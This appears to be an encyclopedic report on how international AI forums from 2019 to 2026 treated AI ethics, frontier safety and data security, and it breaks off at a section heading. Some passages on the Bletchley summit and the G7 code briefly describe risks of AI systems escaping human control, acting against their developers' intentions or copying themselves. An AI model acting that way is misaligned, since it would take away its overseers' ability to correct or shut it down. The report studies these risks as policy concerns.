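# AI safety, ethics and data security on the agendas of international AI forums, 2019 to 2026

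## What the forums are and how an agenda shows priority

An international AI forum is a meeting or standing body where governments discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Some of these forums are decades old and added AI to a broader agenda, while others deal only with AI. Since 2019 their number has grown, and their main subject has shifted from ethical principles to the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in 2023 and 2024, and then to adoption, investment and access from 2025. Most forums produce an outcome document, which may be a declaration that governments sign or a summary that the chair issues.

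### Safety, ethics, data protection and data security

AI safety means preventing serious harm caused by misuse or malfunction of AI systems, or by loss of human control over them. For example, a government laboratory might test a new model before release to learn whether it would help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. AI ethics covers principles for designing and using AI fairly, accountably and with respect for people's rights. Such principles might require a bank to find out why its lending model turns down more applicants from one ethnic group, and to correct the disparity.

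Data protection means the rules on how organisations may collect, use and share personal data, such as a law that lets customers demand a copy of everything a shop holds on them. Data security means protecting data, and the systems that hold it, against theft, leakage and tampering, for example by encrypting a clinic's files. Some governments also use "data security" to mean control over data crossing borders, so uses of the phrase are hard to compare between texts.

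Safety, ethics, data security and data protection overlap in practice. Suppose thieves copy a hospital's patient records and post them online, where an AI developer's web scraper collects them to train a model. The theft is a data security failure, and the developer's use of health data without the patients' consent is a data protection problem. If the hospital served mostly one population and the model gives everyone else worse advice, that is an ethical problem. If someone altered the records before posting them and the model gives a doctor a wrong dose as a result, that is a safety problem. A forum could discuss this incident under any of the four headings, so governments may have discussed a problem even if its usual heading is missing from the agenda.

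### The forums

Two of the forums are still forming. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution 79/325, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. The civil society project CADE reports 163 national delegations in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, so the figure of 193 seems to refer to the states invited rather than those that attended. Tanner and colleagues also report that in Shanghai later in July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier.

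| Forum | Founded | Members | Legal force | Usual subject when it discusses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 1961 | 38 countries, most of them rich | Its decisions bind members; its AI Principles are a recommendation and do not | Principles for trustworthy AI, policy comparison, incident reporting |
| G20 | 1999; leaders have met since 2008 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | Growth, development, the digital economy |
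| G7 | 1975 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | None | Shared positions and codes of conduct for AI developers |
| UNESCO | 1945 | 194 states | Its conventions bind states that ratify them; its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics does not | Ethics, education, culture |
| AI summit series | 2023 | No fixed membership; the host invites | None | Changes with the host |
| UN Global Dialogue | 2025; first met in 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | None | Opportunities, the AI divide, safety, human rights |
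| China-led meetings | World AI Conference, 2018; WAICO agreement, 2026 | Conference guests by invitation; 29 signatories to WAICO | None for conference texts; WAICO has a founding agreement | Development, access, cooperation |

None of these forums has made a binding international rule on how companies may build or sell AI. In practice, they differ mainly in who takes part. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so a safety proposal at the G7 can win unanimous support without any commitment from the country with the second-largest AI industry. According to Dennis, Clifford and colleagues in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (January 2025), China did not regard either body as a legitimate place for global governance, and the summit series was the only AI forum outside the UN in which it considered itself a founding member.

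### How an item reaches an outcome document

The AI summit series (Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025, New Delhi in 2026, and Geneva to follow in June 2027) has the loosest process of the forums. The fullest study of how it works is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford University policy memo that compares the series with the G7, G20, OECD and UN. States usually found an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat, the permanent office that runs its business, then convenes the meetings. The AI summits began without such an organisation and still have none. The memo's 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley Park summit and was its co-lead negotiator for Seoul. They want the series to stay centred on the most advanced AI.

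Countries volunteer to host the summits; the series has no rota or vote for choosing hosts. In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council stated its intention to host the 2027 summit in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) note in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that confirmation came eight months later in New Delhi.

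The host then picks the theme, the name and the guest list. It can choose a safety-focused framing, which treats AI mainly as a source of harm to prevent, or an impact-focused one, which treats it mainly as a source of benefits to spread. Britain invited 28 participants to Bletchley Park, while France expected more than 90 countries. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus has largely followed its host's national priorities. A host does not have to keep its predecessor's subject, and the title has changed every time: AI Safety Summit, AI Seoul Summit, AI Action Summit, AI Impact Summit, Geneva AI Summit.

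Working groups turn a summit's theme into proposals. France and India both set up groups that included people from outside government. Sources disagree about their influence. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, published on the OECD's AI policy site a month before the Paris summit, credited working groups with driving a summit's preparation. Hickok and colleagues, who campaign for a larger civil society role, found that the Paris groups varied in impact and that wide participation in New Delhi did little to connect outside discussions with the decisions. Their account carries more weight because they could judge by two finished summits.

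States then bargain over the text through "sherpas", the personal representatives of heads of government. They work by consensus, without a vote, and the host adjusts the wording until the states whose endorsement it wants can accept it. Most of the bargaining is over before the leaders arrive. On 10 February 2026, officials in Brussels sent national delegations a "revised" draft of the New Delhi declaration (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The final text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) differs from that draft only in small language corrections and the list of endorsers, so the leaders' speeches on 19 February changed nothing of substance.

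A state that dislikes an item can press for weaker wording, sign but withhold support from parts of the package, or refuse to sign. In New Delhi, negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, the "Trusted AI Commons", according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) by the consultancy DGA Group. DGA Group does not identify who wanted the new name, which was already in the draft of 10 February. The EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration but reportedly withheld support from deliverables that it thought duplicated UN work. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026).

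Hosts want many signatures, which gives them a reason to make concessions. India delayed its declaration by a day to collect more, according to an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that such wide endorsement was evidence of an agenda AI companies could approve.

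After the summit closes, no permanent office tracks the promises or hands the file to the next host. Velasco and colleagues weighed three possible scopes for the series: the safety of advanced AI alone, as at Bletchley Park; advanced AI together with its opportunities, as in Seoul; or advanced AI together with many other topics, as in Paris. They proposed to split the work in two:

- A core group, potentially 15 countries and the EU, with both the United States and China inside it, would keep a multi-year roadmap on advanced AI.
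- Each host would set a separate agenda on AI in the public interest, with a wider guest list.

The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and a small staff would stay on from one summit to the next. The memo acknowledges that a standard format might lose the support of leaders, who lend a summit their authority partly because they can shape it.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) returned to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* in July 2026 and found that the series still ran on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Hickok and colleagues describe the same gap but want a different remedy. They would let civil society and poorer countries help set the agenda, which a core group of leading AI states would be unlikely to do. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), Swiss officials told a workshop in May 2026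 that they were considering how to give the series a more institutional structure.

### Five signs of priority

Governments rarely publish a ranked list of AI problems, so an outsider has to infer their priorities. Five signs help, though all of them can mislead: the event's name, its workstreams, the wording of its outcome document, the commitments or institutions it creates, and the list of signatories.

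A forum's name is the easiest sign of priority to read, but it shows little about the priorities of anyone except the host, and a topic dropped from the name can stay on the programme. The name "Geneva AI Summit" includes no specific topic. ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* reports that it was meant to express inclusivity and neutrality. Yet the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) includes safe use of AI within one of the meeting's two stated priorities.

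A topic can also stay on the programme as a heading after its sessions are removed. The Paris summit had five workstreams: one on trust in AI, one on global governance, and others on jobs, on culture and innovation, and on AI that serves the public interest. A month before the summit, Dennis and colleagues called safety a core component of it, inside the trust track. Organisers then removed the safety panels from the official programme at the last minute, according to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), and moved a panel on the international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, to a side event. A list of workstreams records what a host planned, and counting them gives equal weight to tracks that took up ministers' time and tracks that were left to side events.

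Diplomats choose verbs to show how far they are committing themselves. Governments that "take note of" a charter, as they did in New Delhi, promise less than governments that "endorse" it. Counting single words is a poor way to judge priority. DGA Group treats the absence of "inclusivity" from the New Delhi declaration as a sign of softening, but two of the declaration's sections concern affordable access to AI and its use for social empowerment. The heading of another section, "Secure and trusted AI", is too broad to show which concern prevailed, because a government worried about engineered pathogens and a government worried about unreliable chatbots can both sign under it.

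Money, staff and deadlines are better evidence of priority than strong wording. A government that founds an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, has committed resources to the subject. Company pledges are weaker evidence. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) recounts that sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit. These commitments were voluntary and had no legal force, and a civil society group produced a tracker after the deadline passed. Some initiatives are announced before they launch. The Trusted AI Commons had not yet launched publicly when DGA Group wrote shortly after the New Delhi summit. Counting only new initiatives can also understate a priority, because an institute founded in 2023 may still be testing models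 in a year when the summit hardly mentions it.

Signatures show which texts states are willing to accept. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), China signed at Bletchley Park, did not sign the Seoul Declaration and signed again in Paris. The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. At the New Delhi summit, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) raises the possibility that the United States supports voluntary cooperation but opposes formal structures. A long list of signatories can therefore reflect either broad agreement or a text that commits them to little.

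A country's absence from a statement also does not necessarily mean that it refused to join. For example, all the invited participants signed the Bletchley Declaration, but only a smaller group of leaders agreed on an additional statement on safety testing the next day.

### An item's place and a risk's severity

An item's place on an agenda reflects how much attention governments agreed to give it. This may not match the severity of the risk, which depends on how much harm could follow and how likely that harm is. A host may leave out a grave risk because another forum already handles it; Swiss officials have said they want to avoid duplicating the UN Global Dialogue. Governments may also be unable to agree on the worst problem and turn to a smaller one on which they can reach a result in a two-day meeting.

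A narrow agenda can also be good design. Velasco and colleagues attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, partly to its clearly defined scope. That scope excludes lead and mercury, which are also harmful, so a topic's absence from an agenda does not necessarily mean it is unimportant.

The preparations for the Global Dialogue show how much a ranking of priorities depends on who gives it. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

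Even the governments' answer does not rank AI risks by importance, because capacity-building is not a risk. A minister can put capacity-building first and still believe that loss of control over AI would be the worse disaster, because a country without trained staff or computing power could do little about it.

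## 2019 to 2022: ethics leads the agenda

### Why ethics came first

When governments began to write joint texts on AI, most of the systems in use did tasks such as scoring loan applicants, matching faces on camera with police photographs, and choosing which posts each social media user saw. India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, a reprint of UNESCO's 2021 press release, gives driverless cars, personalised news feeds and cancer screening as examples of AI in use. Such systems could do harm without being very capable. A scoring model could hurt thousands of people by making more mistakes about one group than another, and rejected applicants often had no way to find out why they were turned down.

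*Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a review of ethics guidelines, describes the fears then prominent in research and the media that AI might take people's jobs, help malicious actors, escape accountability or spread bias unnoticed. The research it cites includes a 2016 paper on word embeddings, which represent words as numbers. The software had learned from ordinary text the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker".

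Companies and professional bodies responded to these fears with lists of principles. Google and SAP both published theirs in 2018. Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard study of such lists, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 a new set seemed to appear "every other day". Also in 2018, G7 leaders issued the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, and an international conference of data protection authorities adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI. By 2019, diplomats could draw on a large body of existing wording about fairness and accountability. A few of the early lists, including the OpenAI Charter and the Future of Life Institute's principles, also dealt with far more capable systems, but governments took up little of that material until 2023.

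### The OECD principles and the G20

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's member governments adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society had prepared the ground in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The text has five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI:

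1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing economic and gender inequalities.
2. **Human-centred values and fairness.** Organisations should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Privacy and data protection come in here, in a list that also includes non-discrimination, dignity and labour rights.
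3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should function properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety risks.
5. **Accountability.** The organisations and people behind a system answer for its proper functioning and for respecting the other four principles.

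Safety in this list means that the product works reliably and does not injure anyone, much as it does for a car or a medical device. Its fourth place is little indication of its importance, because the governments added that the principles are complementary and that readers should consider them as a whole.

The second half of the text contains five recommendations to governments: invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, create a favourable policy environment, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. Much of this would have suited the Paris or New Delhi summits. The preamble refers to turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". OECD governments wanted companies and citizens to adopt AI, and expected them to do so only if they trusted it. Impact-focused framing was therefore a strong element of the ethics period from the start.

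The G20 endorsed the OECD's principles within three weeks. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019) reports that trade and digital ministers backed them in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, and the leaders welcomed them in Osaka at the end of the month, at a summit that also took up cross-border data flows. This extended the OECD's language to non-members such as China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

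In the annex to the ministers' statement, however, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note" of the recommendations to governments. Ministers were more willing to agree on how AI developers should behave than on what governments should do. When they met online in July 2020, they reaffirmed the principles and attached many examples of national policy. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI* shows that they grouped these examples under headings such as investment in research and an enabling policy environment. Those headings come from the recommendations they had only taken note of a year earlier.

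The OECD has revised its text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that the principles cover generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Before the second revision, it collected its adherents' views on the main risks and opportunities of advanced AI systems for an implementation report, OECD (2024). Ministers then adopted the larger set of changes on 3 May 2024:

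- If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely.
- Safeguards should cover misuse, whether intentional or not, and uses outside a system's intended purpose.
- Developers and users of AI should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- The first principle now refers to environmental sustainability.
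- The heading of the second principle now includes the word "privacy".
- Risk management moved to the accountability principle, in more detail than before.

The clause on overriding and shutting down systems brought the OECD closer to AI safety in the sense of keeping control over AI. Governments added it six months after the Bletchley Park summit but kept the five-principle structure. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, now endorse the principles.

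### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's text took longer to write and covers more subjects. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, commissioned it in November 2019. The secretariat sent a draft to governments in 2020. Of the 193 member states, 48 returned written comments, as did two observers, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). UNESCO nevertheless describes the result as the work of all 193 member states, which adopted it in November 2021. The United States, which left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023, was not among them.

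UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow, in this order:

1. Proportionality and doing no harm
2. Safety and security
3. Fairness and non-discrimination
4. Sustainability
5. Privacy and data protection
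6. Human oversight and determination
7. Transparency and explainability
8. Responsibility and accountability
9. Awareness and literacy
10. Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance

Several of the principles go further than the OECD's. Under the first principle, governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and a human should make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake. The safety principle defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack, and covers ecosystems as well as people. Under a separate privacy principle, states should set up data protection frameworks with judicial backing, and organisations should assess how their algorithms affect privacy.

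UNESCO also looked at longer-term issues than the OECD did, though different ones from the later safety summits. Its long-term concern was that AI might challenge people's special sense of experience and agency, and with it their understanding of themselves. It treated loss of control mainly as a question of responsibility. Humans may choose to hand over decisions in limited contexts, but they keep ultimate responsibility, and states should not give AI systems legal personality.

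Eleven policy areas turn the principles into tasks for governments: ethical impact assessment, governance, data policy, development cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Data policy includes both data protection and data security. Individuals should be able to access and erase their personal data, and states should ensure full security for sensitive records such as health, genetic and criminal data. Under the governance chapter, governments and international organisations should develop standards with measurable, testable levels of safety, so that assessors can judge systems objectively. This proposal would have fitted the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit, and it came two years before the first AI safety institutes.

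UNESCO expected that many countries would lack the laws, skills or infrastructure to apply the Recommendation. It promised a readiness assessment that governments could use to examine their legal, social, economic, educational and technical conditions. It published the method in 2023, and dozens of governments have since used it. An assessment can show that a country has no data protection authority, or too few engineers to audit a public system. Participation is voluntary, and the assessment does not measure whether a country follows the Recommendation.

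### Two counts of ethics guidelines

Two research groups tried to find out whether all these principles amounted to a consensus. Jobin and colleagues at ETH Zurich looked for guidelines first on four web pages that collected links, then in the results of six Google searches, and then in the references of what they had found. They added new ones until 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles, and ended up with 84 documents. Two researchers then grouped the passages on ethics under eleven principles.

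No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in 6.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, compared 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy in 97% and safety and security in 81%.

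| Text or study | Safety | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Fourth of five, together with robustness and security | Within the second principle | Within the second principle |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Second of ten, together with security | Fifth of ten | Third of ten |
| Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | 71%, within non-maleficence | 56% | 81% |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | 81%, together with security | 97% | 100% |

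Both studies found fairness more often than safety or privacy, so the finding that it was central in these years is reasonably solid. The order of safety and privacy is much less certain. Jobin and colleagues found safety more often than privacy, while Fjeld and colleagues found the reverse. Both studied the same wave of documents, so the difference must come from which documents they chose and how they grouped the passages.

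Jobin and colleagues counted a document towards the 71% for non-maleficence if it mentioned safety, security, harm, protection, prevention or several related ideas. In the passages they read, harm mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. A guideline about biased hiring software could therefore count towards the 71%. The figure does not measure how many organisations worried about losing control of AI, and it does not show that AI safety in the later sense was already a leading concern.

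Another limit of counting documents is that each counts once, whether it came from the European Commission or a small software firm, and whether it gives privacy a chapter or a single word. The sample also depends on who publishes and in which language. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents, while no African or South American country appeared except through international organisations. The researchers read only five European languages and acknowledged a likely bias towards English. Their table of issuers doesn't include China.

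Guidelines can also use the same words but leave conflicts over what to do unresolved. Jobin and colleagues give the example of bias in training data. One remedy is to collect more data about more kinds of people, but people with strong control over their own data may refuse to supply it. A guideline that endorses both fairness and privacy may not specify which takes priority in such a case.

### The objection that principles change little

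Critics doubted from the beginning that such texts would change what companies and governments did. Jobin and colleagues report suspicions that companies involved in writing them were recasting social problems as technical ones and hoped to avoid regulation by showing that they could govern themselves. Their own results partly supported the critics, because the guidelines left it unclear who should enforce them, which principle should prevail in a conflict and how an organisation could comply. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on Fjeld's study, Downes highlights the researchers' admission of a "wide and thorny gap" between the concepts and their achievement.

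The intergovernmental texts have the same weakness, since neither the OECD's recommendation nor UNESCO's is binding. Governments with large surveillance programmes could therefore join the consensus against mass surveillance without taking on any legal obligation.

Defenders answer that principles often come before law. UNESCO claims in a flyer that its Recommendation "anticipates moral obligations yet to be codified". There is good evidence that some of the principles' wording passed into later legal texts. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both from 2024, define an AI system in almost the same terms as the OECD's revised definition. The AI Act also bans certain forms of social scoring, as UNESCO had urged. It is harder to show that the principles caused the law. The European Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its text,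 so both may reflect the same public concerns.

The convention is the best test of the defenders' argument because it is meant to bind governments. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Announcing Albania's signature, the Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first binding international treaty to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day.

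By October 2026 the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to its status list. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. A signature expresses support, but only ratification binds a party. The convention has not yet entered into force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Because the EU is not a member state, four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states.

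Even then, the treaty's effect on companies will vary, because parties must address the risks from private AI developers and users but can choose how. The EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act, which it had passed anyway, so the treaty changes little for companies operating there. Norway has undertaken to apply the treaty's main obligations directly to private actors. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The treaty would make the most difference in a country that has no comparable AI law and makes a commitment like Norway's when it ratifies.

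On this evidence, the critics were right about the years up to 2022, when governments did not turn their principles into any binding international rules. But they were too pessimistic about what could follow, because shared definitions and agreed lists of concerns made later laws easier to draft. Parliaments still had to provide for enforcement.

### Where the ethics work went

In its Recommendation, UNESCO asked governments and multinational companies to put AI ethics on the agenda of other international forums. To some extent they did, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 still mentioned fairness, accountability and bias. But ethics no longer led the agenda when heads of government met to discuss AI, and much of the work on it continued in specialised settings.

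UNESCO itself created one of these, the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which met in Prague in December 2022, in Kranj, Slovenia, in February 2024 and in Bangkok in June 2025. The summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris took place during the same period, so governments were discussing ethics in one series of meetings while safety, and later investment, led the agenda of the other.

The Council of Europe has been the most active on discrimination and human rights in 2026, addressing much the same harms as those in the news in 2018. *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (Council of Europe, 2026) presents a tool, funded by the Council, that helps people detect algorithmic discrimination and seek redress. In October the Council announced an agreement with Microsoft to cooperate on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). The equality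 committee of its parliamentary assembly, PACE, has called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls, warning that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

Governments have done more on AI ethics since 2022 than they did while it led the agenda, judging by the most important signs of priority: institutions, money and legal commitments. The work has mostly moved to its own forums rather than stopped. It no longer gets regular attention from heads of government, which may be one reason progress is slow. More than two years after the convention opened for signature, the EU had ratified it, but no individual state had.

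## 2023 and 2024: frontier safety leads at Bletchley Park and Seoul

### Why leaders turned to frontier AI

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within a few months the chatbot had 100 million monthly users. Most earlier AI products did one job, so governments could leave each product to whichever regulator oversaw its use. ChatGPT could draft a contract, answer a medical question and write computer code, and no single regulator covered all of those uses. Even the developers of such models could not fully predict what the next one could do.

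People in the field began to warn governments publicly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models bigger than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, the three executives also met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June.

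The British government had changed course within months. In a white paper of March 2023, ministers had called it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. That spring they also promised £100 million to a taskforce to spread the use of safe and reliable models and build British capabilities. They then appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead it and shifted its focus to safety. In November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute, so a budget intended largely for adoption went to testing models for danger.

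### The Hiroshima Process

In May 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on how developers of the most advanced models should behave. On 30 October, G7 leaders welcomed two results, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct (G7, 2023). President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day (VentureBeat, *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*), and the British summit at Bletchley Park opened two days later.

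The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 voluntary actions. Developers should test models before and after release, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, guard against theft and intrusion, and help users to recognise AI-generated content. They should also give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education, and protect personal data and intellectual property. When they test a model, they should pay attention to these risks:

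- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or data protection law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

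The G7 listed weapons and self-copying models alongside bias and privacy, and asked developers to test for all of them. Governments did not have to separate these two groups of risks when dealing with frontier models, but Britain did so at Bletchley Park because it wanted a narrower meeting.

In the code, the G7 also promised to develop tools for monitoring whether developers followed it. The main one is an OECD questionnaire that opened in February 2025. In the first round, 19 organisations submitted reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. A simpler version followed on 28 May 2026, and the OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that have pledged to complete it. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic were not on the launch list. The code was written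 for developers of the most advanced models, but the reporting scheme is now open to almost any organisation that works with AI. Because organisations describe their own practices, the reports are better evidence of what they are willing to put in writing than of what they do.

### A summit about two kinds of risk

British officials began with a broad definition of AI safety. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, they described it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including physical, psychological and economic harm to anyone from a single person to the whole world. Biased hiring software would fall within that definition. They then limited the summit to harms most likely to arise from frontier models, and from a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, and chose two categories:

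- **Misuse.** Someone uses a new AI capability for a biological attack or a cyberattack, to develop a dangerous technology, or to interfere with critical systems.
- **Loss of control.** An advanced system acts against the values and intentions that its developers tried to give it.

Officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national policy and other international processes. They named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Hiroshima Process and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that supports applied work on responsible AI. They said they did not mean to minimise these risks. A UK government discussion paper for the summit, not presented as policy, covered a wider range of risks than the summit programme, with social harms alongside misuse and loss of control.

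The case for a new forum rested on its membership as well as its subject. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley Park that belonged to neither the G7, the OECD nor the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. China was the most important of these, and although some Conservative politicians opposed inviting it, Sunak's team thought an agreement without Chinese support would mean far less. The narrow agenda may have made agreement easier, since governments that disagree about surveillance and free speech can still agree that terrorists should not get help with a pathogen. Even so, CSIS observed, the discussion of cyberattacks covered only criminals and other non-state actors and avoided the accusations that Washington and Beijing make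 against each other.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with the benefits of AI for health, education, food security and the climate. The governments then recognised concerns from the ethics period: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. They added the danger of manipulated or deceptive content, and described all of these issues as "critically important" and urgent.

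On ethical concerns, the governments at Bletchley Park only welcomed the efforts of existing forums. Their commitments became more specific from the next paragraph of the declaration, where they turned to "particular safety risks" at the frontier. They named two sources of danger: intentional misuse, and unintended problems in controlling systems so that they follow human intentions. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. They wrote that the most significant capabilities could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident.

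Disinformation is the odd item in this group because the organisers had listed misinformation among the wider social risks that other forums should handle. It was included anyway as something frontier models could make worse, so the boundary between frontier harms and present harms was already unclear when governments signed. For example, a fake recording of a candidate, ordinarily an election problem, becomes a frontier problem if a new model can produce thousands of convincing ones an hour.

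The governments' own agenda covered only frontier risks and had two parts. First, they would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Second, they would develop national policies to keep people safe from those risks, along with more openness from developers, suitable measures for evaluating models, tools for safety testing and more scientific capacity in the public sector. They also promised to support an international research network on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

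Despite this division of work, participants disagreed about which risks should come first, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but many wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy as those at the frontier. CSIS reports that delegates regarded the systems of 2023 as relatively easy to control and worried about later ones.

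Participants also discussed bolder policies but left them for later summits. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Some suggested that governments should presume a powerful model dangerous until its developer showed otherwise, and make it pass a series of checks before release. Others proposed that governments test models early in training, limit how often a system may fail, or require an off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The proposed series of checks came closest to what ministers took up in Seoul.

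On the summit's second day, ten countries, the EU and leading developers endorsed a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before and after release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the tests should cover dangers to national security and public safety as well as significant harm to society. China had joined the summit's general declaration but was not in the smaller group that endorsed this more practical plan.

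### The dispute over scope and guests

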